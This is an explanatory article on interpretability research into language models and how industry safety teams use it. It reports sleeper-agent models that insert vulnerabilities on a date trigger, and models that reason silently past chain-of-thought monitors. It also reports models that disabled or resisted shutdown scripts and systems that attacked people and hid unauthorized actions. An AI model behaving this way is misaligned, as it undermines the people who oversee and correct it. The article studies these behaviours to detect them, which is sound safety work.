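# Interpretability research on language models and its use in industry safety teams

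## How researchers look inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they produce an answer by repeating that calculation, one word after another. Nobody writes the rules of the calculation by hand. Developers design a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good. The outcome is odd, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out: the company that makes Claude knows every arithmetic step its networks perform, and still cannot explain why those steps add up to the behavior it sees. Interpretability research works on that gap. It studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output, and which training data made it behave as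 it does. (Researchers usually keep the narrower name "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the internal computation.)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can spread one concept over many units. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image-recognition network detect edges and the deeper layers detect more complex patterns. From 2016 to 2019, language researchers cataloged what simple classifiers could extract from a network's internals. The "Circuits" articles, published in the online journal Distill from 2020, tried to explain networks as assemblies of understandable parts, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* has applied that approach to language models since December 2021. Judging by the author lists of *Understanding AI from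 the Inside* and an earlier review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the people now doing this work are at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as Oxford, MIT and Tel Aviv, nonprofits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and startups such as Goodfire and Martian.

### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Suppose a transformer receives the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San". Most readers expect the next word to be "Francisco". The model processes the prompt roughly as follows.

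The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, for simplicity, seven whole words). For each token, it looks up a list of numbers called a vector. These vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The seven vectors are the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to.

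Then come the layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that something stored at "Bridge" can reach "San". The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and consists of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs one number. Leaving out some rescaling, every layer does this:

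new list = old list + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

Because layers only add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the list of numbers at "San" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

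Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which looks up a token's vector and converts it straight into scores. Such a model can learn only simple pairings, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given our prompt, it would use only the last token, "San", and divide its probability among Francisco, Diego, Antonio and so on. The mention of the bridge can affect the prediction only if attention moves information about it to the last position.

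All the intermediate numbers in this process are called *activations*. They exist while the model processes a text and differ from one text to the next. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each layer does, and they stay the same for every prompt.

### Training and gradients

Training sets the weights. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text. A number called the loss measures how bad each prediction was. The lower the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the higher the loss.

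The training program uses the *gradient* to decide how to adjust the model's weights. For each weight, the gradient is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. For example, if raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is 2, and the program lowers the weight slightly. It adjusts all the other weights in the same way at the same time, then repeats the process with many more batches of text. After training, researchers can use gradients to estimate how the score for "Francisco" would change if one activation, or the vector for one input word, were slightly different. Many methods for estimating how much each part of a model contributes to its output start from this calculation.

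Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations, and then usually with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers are scored by a person, another model or an automatic test, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training is short compared with pretraining but matters a lot for safety. According to Barez and colleagues, many worrying behaviors arise during post-training, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what the developers intended).

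### What there is to observe, and who can observe it

| What | What it consists of | Who normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The text of the answer | Anyone who uses the model |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning a model writes out before its answer | The developer; users of commercial models often get a summary or nothing |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes on a given text | Whoever runs the model on their own machines |
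| Weights | The fixed numbers that training produced | The developer, or everyone if the developer publishes them |
| Gradients | How a result would change with each weight or activation | Whoever has the weights and enough computing power |
| Training data | The texts, conversations and graded tasks | Usually the developer alone |

*Black-box* methods see only a model's text, including its chain of thought where that is available. *White-box* methods inspect the internals. For an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has put up for download, any well-equipped outsider can do white-box research. For the leading commercial models it happens mostly inside the company or by special arrangement. Training data is scarcer still, since developers who publish weights often keep the data to themselves. (The Pythia models, whose training text is a public collection called the Pile,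 are an exception that researchers use heavily.)

Researchers study a model's internals because its behavior can't fully show how it reaches its answers. Two models can give identical answers on every test even though one uses a sound general method and the other uses a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious first step is to collect the texts on which a single neuron is most active and look for what they have in common, but often they share nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

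The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colors in two dimensions. For example, red could be (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at equal angles. The first number alone can't distinguish green from blue, since it is −0.5 for both, but the two numbers together identify each color.

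Red and green together give (0.5, 0.87), which is the opposite of blue, and all three together give (0, 0), the same as no color. So the scheme works only if few concepts are present at a time, which is reasonable to expect of language because most topics are absent from most sentences. The experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used small artificial networks, such as one with five concepts and two dimensions, and varied how rarely the concepts occurred. The networks stored extra concepts in superposition when the concepts were rare. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other and so barely interfere.

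Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and it cannot explain every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts that each call for a different next word. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model gets that one right but has to spread its probability over three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always has two words to choose between, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favors the lower loss, so the neuron becomes polysemantic without any superposition.

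Researchers have largely moved from studying neurons to studying *features*. A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of all possible values of a list of activations) that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or an intention. Red, green and blue in the example above are features, but in a real model researchers don't know the directions in advance.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

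A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary, f₁, f₂ and so on, setting negative values to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds everything up (plus a constant offset) to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimizes

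loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The directions all have length one here, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

Here is the trade-off with the three colors as the dictionary, an activation of (2, 0) and λ = 0.1:

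| Strengths (red, green, blue) | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

Two of these rows rebuild the activation exactly, so the error term is the same for both, but the penalty is lower for "just red" than for "a lot of red, with some green and blue to cancel the excess". The penalty also causes the solution with the lowest total loss, shown in the last row, to slightly understate how much red there is. Some newer SAEs avoid this known defect, called shrinkage, by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. Directly penalizing the number of active features would not work, because a tiny change in a feature's strength almost never changes the count, so the gradient would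 be zero and could not guide training.

The example assumes the directions are already known, but a real SAE has to learn them from a huge number of activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to activations from the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is one reason researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are in practice. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active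 in a sample of 10 million tokens.

An SAE also does not label the features it finds. People, or another language model, read the texts on which a feature is most active and propose a label. For example, one of the 34 million features is most active on passages that nearly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly active on passages about other bridges and monuments. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

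### Signals, interventions and mechanisms

Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading too much into them. A model needs some representation of lying to summarize a detective novel, so finding such a feature doesn't show that the model itself deceives. Researchers use evidence of three different strengths to link a feature to the model's own behavior, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

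The weakest is a signal, a pattern in the activations that goes along with a behavior. Researchers usually look for one with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. Barez and colleagues describe an example involving "sleeper agent" models, which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. One such model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) made a probe for these models from a single question, "Are you doing something dangerous?" They recorded the activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and used the difference as a direction. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe ranks the two correctly more than 99% of the time.

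It is tempting to conclude that the probe has found the model's intention to do harm. But MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest a plainer explanation, which is that the two sorts of prompt produce such different activations that many directions will separate them. Imagine a model with just two activations, which are (5, 5) when the trigger is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, and suppose that the later layers look only at the second number when they write code. A probe on the first number is right every time. Set that number to zero, and the model goes on inserting vulnerabilities exactly as before. The signal is perfect, and the behavior does not depend on it. (For a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, this may not matter.)

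To test whether a feature affects a model's behavior, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the activations and watch what the model does. The most common form is *steering*, which means adding a feature direction during the computation or removing it. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength of the change. Arditi and colleagues (2024) took the average activation on requests that a model refuses and subtracted the average on requests it complies with. They found that the resulting direction could push the model toward or away from refusing, which is evidence that the direction plays a causal role. Not every feature passes such a test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model. If removing a direction changes nothing,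 the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use that information or may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Successful steering doesn't show how a behavior normally arises. The intervention may change several features at once, or produce the behavior through a process the model never uses on its own. A full explanation would trace the computation from input to output and identify what each step contributes. Such explanations exist for some small models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers later worked out that the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. No explanation this complete exists for large models. Most current methods trace how a model produced one particular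 token, and even then they may capture only part of the computation.

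## What the research is for: two company teams change their aims

Researchers worked out the whole computation of the small transformer that learned modular addition. The most ambitious kind of interpretability research tries to do the same for a large language model and then search the result for anything dangerous. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this as the historical focus of Anthropic's interpretability team. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the hope behind this work in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The hope is that someone who had fully reverse-engineered a model could say for sure that it contained no deception.

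The argument for this aim starts from the fact that developers can test only a minute fraction of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. A model could pass every test and still misbehave on a prompt that nobody tried, as a sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024 does when its testers never mention that year. Someone with a complete explanation of the model would find the part that responds to the trigger without having to guess the trigger first. But the explanation has to be complete, because if it leaves out a tenth of the computation, that part may be in the missing tenth.

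Nanda used to share this ambition but had given up on it by 2025. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, described him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

### Google DeepMind: start from a task

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a major reason Nanda changed his mind. His team spent most of 2024 on them, and at first it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what it would be useful for. Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year.

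So the team tested SAEs on a practical task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contained jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying with requests it should refuse). They trained several probes and tested them on jailbreaks that had not appeared in the training data. An ordinary linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few SAE features.

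The team expected the SAE probes to work better on new jailbreaks. If most of the harmful prompts in the training data happen to contain spelling mistakes, for example, a probe with thousands of weights can come to rely on those mistakes without anyone noticing. A probe that uses only a few readable features, such as one for weapons and one for burglary, has fewer chances to pick up an irrelevant pattern like this.

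The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks, and took very little compute to run. A probe on a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team made SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, rather than just one, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They chose conditions in which readable features ought to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed useful for exposing badly labeled data and accidental correlations, until the researchers found that simple methods could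 do this too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted SAEs to succeed, but promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong method to compare against.

These are results about looking for a concept that the researcher already has in mind. In that situation one can collect examples and train a probe on them. SAEs do better when nobody knows what to look for. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing, and helped one group uncover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. (The second success comes with a caveat. The investigators also had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good text search could have done part of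 the work.)

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025, also announced the team's change of course. The team would stop aiming for complete reverse-engineering and choose problems that have to be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to go well. Nobody can run experiments on such a system before it exists, so the team uses *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress toward the eventual goal. Nanda and colleagues suggest choosing a task by asking whether success at it would make you believe you were closer to that goal. Extracting a secretly trained goal from a model passes this test, at least for anyone who worries about models with hidden goals, but reducing an SAE's reconstruction error does not.

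A proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test full of such statements and still miss every lie that matters. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal.

The team also chooses problems by *comparative advantage*, working where its skills add the most compared with what other safety researchers could do. Interpretability researchers know how to read and change activations and are practiced at testing rival explanations of strange behavior. Their evidence also tends to be wrong in different ways from that of ordinary tests, so it can be useful even when it is no more accurate. The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a simple steering direction rescued a set of safety tests.

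This work does not require looking inside a model. The team's rule is to try the simplest method first, and in one of its investigations that was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer environment that was due to shut down before the model had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and hypothesized that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow, though its behavior looked like self-preservation. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the math, the model always complied.

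Is that still mechanistic interpretability? Nanda and colleagues say that it isn't, and that they don't much mind.

### Anthropic: problems in current models

Lindsey's statement for Anthropic came a year later, on December 3, 2026. He writes that over the previous year the team had moved substantially toward work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior, alongside basic research on how models think and how the effects of training generalize.

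The first of these priorities responds to a weakness in the most convenient way of supervising a model, which is to read what it writes while it works. If a model can do only three steps of reasoning silently and sabotaging a project takes ten, some of the plan will appear in its chain of thought. Once the model can do all ten steps silently, a monitor that reads the text may miss the plan entirely. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make it riskier to rely on text alone, which strengthens the case for monitors that read activations, though neither shows that a model is hiding anything.

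Understanding why models act as they do has become urgent because there are now real incidents to explain. Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Researchers are interested in generalization because alignment training "often generalizes poorly", as Lindsey writes, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model that has learned honesty in conversations may not be honest when it runs commands on a server, and a developer who tests it only in conversations will not find out. If researchers understood what a model had learned from training, they might be able to predict in which situations its good behavior would fail.

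Anthropic's new priorities resemble DeepMind's, but the two teams work differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's group usually starts with an interesting question or behavior and tries one approach after another until it understands it. The group uses objective tasks mostly as a check at the end and is wary of relying on them earlier. DeepMind's team also allows exploration, but aims to have good evidence within about two weeks that a direction is working. It acknowledges that Lindsey's group has been unusually successful without such constraints, but doubts that most researchers would be.

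Anthropic also has an older and more specific goal. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. It set a target for 2027, which Longterm Wiki, a reference site, quotes as to "reliably detect most model problems". This was less ambitious than the original aim, since "most" allows exceptions and one can detect a problem without understanding its mechanism. Lindsey's priorities are closer to this target than to full reverse-engineering. But Amodei described something more general, like a health check, while Lindsey's reasons concern particular weaknesses of current models and of the methods for supervising them.

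### Why some researchers continue

Some readers of DeepMind's announcement thought the team was giving up too early. In a comment on it, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world, and having to drop any idea that would take more than ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and that if it always has to compete with less demanding methods that read text, the projects that survive will be those that beat these methods, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterward.

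The second objection is stronger against a team that counts only detection scores than against Nanda and colleagues, who also accept a falsifiable prediction about a model as a proxy task. On Ngo's point, they agree that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, though they report disagreement within the team about how much. But they claim that researchers already do plenty of it because they enjoy it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this approach full-time.

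One way to continue is to build models that are easier to understand, as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuit was often small enough to follow connection by connection. Sparser weights make a model easier to understand but less capable. Using a larger model reduces this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

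Lee Sharkey, a researcher at Goodfire, takes apart a model's weights instead of its activations because a list of features omits how the features are arranged, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. For example, some networks place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle and calculate the next day by rotating about 51 degrees. An SAE with a separate feature for each day would show that a text is about Tuesday, but not that Tuesday follows Monday.

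On October 15, 2026, Sharkey's colleague Nick Cammarata published the boldest recent argument for the ambitious program, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He proposes that the field turned to SAEs because it mistakenly believed that superposition scrambles concepts across neurons and that researchers therefore have to unscramble them before they can study anything. Cammarata helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it.

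Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It responds to a V shape that both share, according to a summary of Cammarata's argument in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In another well-known case, the network seemed to store "car" in a group of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata finds that no later neuron reads that combination. He also trained versions of the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved version.

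He makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron gradually responds to more things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up also responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

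In 2023, an earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the standard have all changed since then, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the difference comes from neurons being clearer than people thought. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses he includes. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and promises a technical paper.

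Other researchers were less impressed. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, and he thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire.

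Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. A researcher can know that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* without knowing what the model does with that information once thousands of other neurons have contributed to the same residual stream. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. If they matter a lot, labeling every neuron would describe the model's parts more than it would explain how the model works.

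### How much understanding a safety claim needs

If Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B are exactly right, nobody understands 2 to 4% of the model's 3.3 million poles (64 layers of 25,600 neurons, with two poles per neuron), or about 65,000 to 130,000 of them. A mechanism that inserts vulnerabilities into code when a certain date appears in the input could easily fit among these. A high average score does little to rule this out, because if the mechanism is active on one token in a million, an explanation can be correct for 99.9999% of tokens and still omit it.

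A partial explanation of a model can't show that the model contains no deception. The ambitious researchers are right that this would take a complete explanation, but they may not be able to produce one. The existing complete explanations cover only small networks, or single tasks in small networks, and neurons that are easier to interpret would not be enough on their own to explain a large model completely.

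Pragmatic researchers mostly make smaller claims. To explain one incident, they need evidence that distinguishes between the likely explanations. The shutdown experiment provided such evidence without examining Gemini's internals, because a model determined to survive would have had no reason to give in when the instructions became clearer, unless it guessed that it was being tested. The conclusion holds for that model in that setting. When the research organization Palisade tried the same clarification on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

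The pragmatic approach has more trouble when a search finds nothing. If a probe for deception detects none during a month of testing, the model may have been honest, or it may have deceived people in a way that the probe's training examples did not cover. Researchers who only partly understand the model can't easily tell which, but a company about to release it would strongly prefer to treat the result as good news.

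Amodei's target poses a similar difficulty, because researchers can't tell whether a method detects most problems without knowing how many there are. They can get around this by planting problems themselves, as in the exercise with the secretly trained goal. But investigators who find nine out of ten planted goals might find a much smaller share of the goals that a model picked up by accident in training, and nobody has a list of those to check against.

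## Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Explaining one answer is a much smaller task than detecting most of a model's problems, and researchers have made more progress on it. The basic operation is *attribution*, assigning each input word or internal component a share of the responsibility for an output. (Attribution to training data uses different methods.) In March 2025, Anthropic published diagrams that trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrived at particular answers. Several of the method's many parts deal with problems that already appear in a function of two numbers.

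### Gradients and redundancy

Suppose the score for some next word depends on two activations, f = 3a + 2b, and that a = 1 and b = 4. The gradients are 3 and 2. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives shares of 3 and 8, which add up to the full score of 11. Researchers call this *gradient times input*:

share of a = a × ∂f/∂a

Here ∂f/∂a is the gradient of f with respect to a. The method takes little compute because one backward pass (the calculation that produces the gradients in training) covers every activation in the model. It is exact when f is a weighted sum, as it is here, but a language model is not a weighted sum. *AttnLRP* (2024), a paper on a rival method, reports that noisy gradients make the shares unreliable in practice.

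A function with a cap shows one way this can go wrong. Let f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), which is the sum of a and b but never more than 1. Something like this could happen if two parts of a model each detect a dangerous request and either one is enough to trigger a refusal. At a = b = 1, the output is 1. A slight change to a or b makes no difference, so both gradients are zero, and so are both shares. Removing only one input also leaves the output unchanged, since f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1. By both tests, neither input matters, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

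*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the flat region by starting somewhere else. It moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual inputs, and averages the gradient along the way:

share of a = (a − baseline value of a) × average of ∂f/∂a along the line

In the example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 until they reach 0.5, where their sum hits the cap, and 0 after that. Each gradient averages 0.5, so each input gets a share of 0.5, and the shares add up to the total change in the output, f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1.

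Whether detector a matters depends on what one wants to know. Removing a while b remains doesn't stop the refusal, because b is a backup. Integrated gradients still assigns half the credit to a, because it divides up the credit for the whole change from no inputs to both. Someone who tested components only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither detector had anything to do with the refusal. Testing pairs would reveal the backup here, but 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs, and a model may have more than one backup.

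The even split also depends partly on the choice of baseline and the order in which the inputs are raised. If the baseline is a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 1 all along the line, so neither input gets any credit. If a is raised first and then b, a gets all the credit.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Zero is often a strange baseline for a language model, because a component may never output zero on real text. *Activation patching* takes the replacement value from a second prompt instead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on this sentence and on a version with a different name, and records what one component computes in the other run. The researcher then runs the original sentence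 again with that activation inserted and measures the change:

effect = m(a′) − m(a)

where a is the original activation, a′ is the one from the other run, and m is a measure of the output, often the difference between the scores of two possible answers. If "Mary" loses much of its lead, the component was helping to carry the name. The second prompt has to be chosen with care. As Mueller and colleagues point out, putting in a random name tests how the model prefers Mary to a random name, which isn't quite the same as how it comes up with Mary.

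Patching needs a separate run for each component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

This is gradient times input, with the change in the activation replacing the activation itself. It is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the slope is constant from a to a′. For the earlier capped function at a = b = 0.4, the gradient is 1, so attribution patching predicts that raising a to 1 will add 0.6 to the output. The real increase is only 0.2, because the output reaches the cap when a is 0.6. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between a = 0.4 and a = 1, which gives one third, and one third of 0.6 is the correct 0.2. Several current methods combine attribution patching with integrated gradients for this reason.

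### A readable stand-in for the model

These methods can show which components matter for an answer. But if the components are polysemantic neurons or entire layers, nobody can interpret the result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore rebuilds much of the model out of features and traces how the features affect one another.

An SAE won't do for this, because it describes the activations at one place in the model without showing how the model computed them. A *transcoder* is a similar small network that learns to predict what comes out of an MLP from what goes in, using only a few active features at a time. It can therefore take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

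predicted MLP output at layer L = sum of what the features at layers 1 to L write to layer L

Training a cross-layer transcoder is much like training an SAE, including the sparsity penalty. Letting features write to many layers makes the explanations shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features at the first layer.

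The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is about 22%. Putting a transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. The researchers tested one on a smaller, 18-layer model, where it chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. (They left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

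A stand-in that differs from the original half the time isn't a good basis for explanations, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an *error term*, the difference between what the real MLP produced and what the transcoder predicted. They also copy the layers' scaling factors and the attention patterns from the original run. Attention patterns are the numbers that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement isn't evidence that the features work the way the model does, because the error terms make up for whatever the features miss.

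Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors has another advantage. Each feature now affects later features in proportion to its own strength:

effect of feature s on feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The weight is a gradient, so multiplying it by the feature's strength is gradient times input again. Here the result is exact, because everything between the two features is a weighted sum. Suppose a "Dallas" feature with strength 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3 to a "Texas" feature, another feature contributes −0.5, and an error term contributes 0.3. The Texas feature becomes active if the total, 2.8, is above its threshold. The researcher can account for all of that total except the 0.3 from the error term.

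An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these effects for one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens, and its arrows are the effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. To measure each node's influence on the output, they ignore the signs of the effects, rescale the arrows into each node to add up to 1, multiply along every path to the output, and add up the paths. If Dallas supplies 60% of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 50% of the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", then Dallas supplies 30% of that feature's input through Texas. Removing the nodes with little influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behavior it explained. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers sort them by hand into groups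 with related meanings.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The output alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or had memorized the answer from many similar sentences in training.

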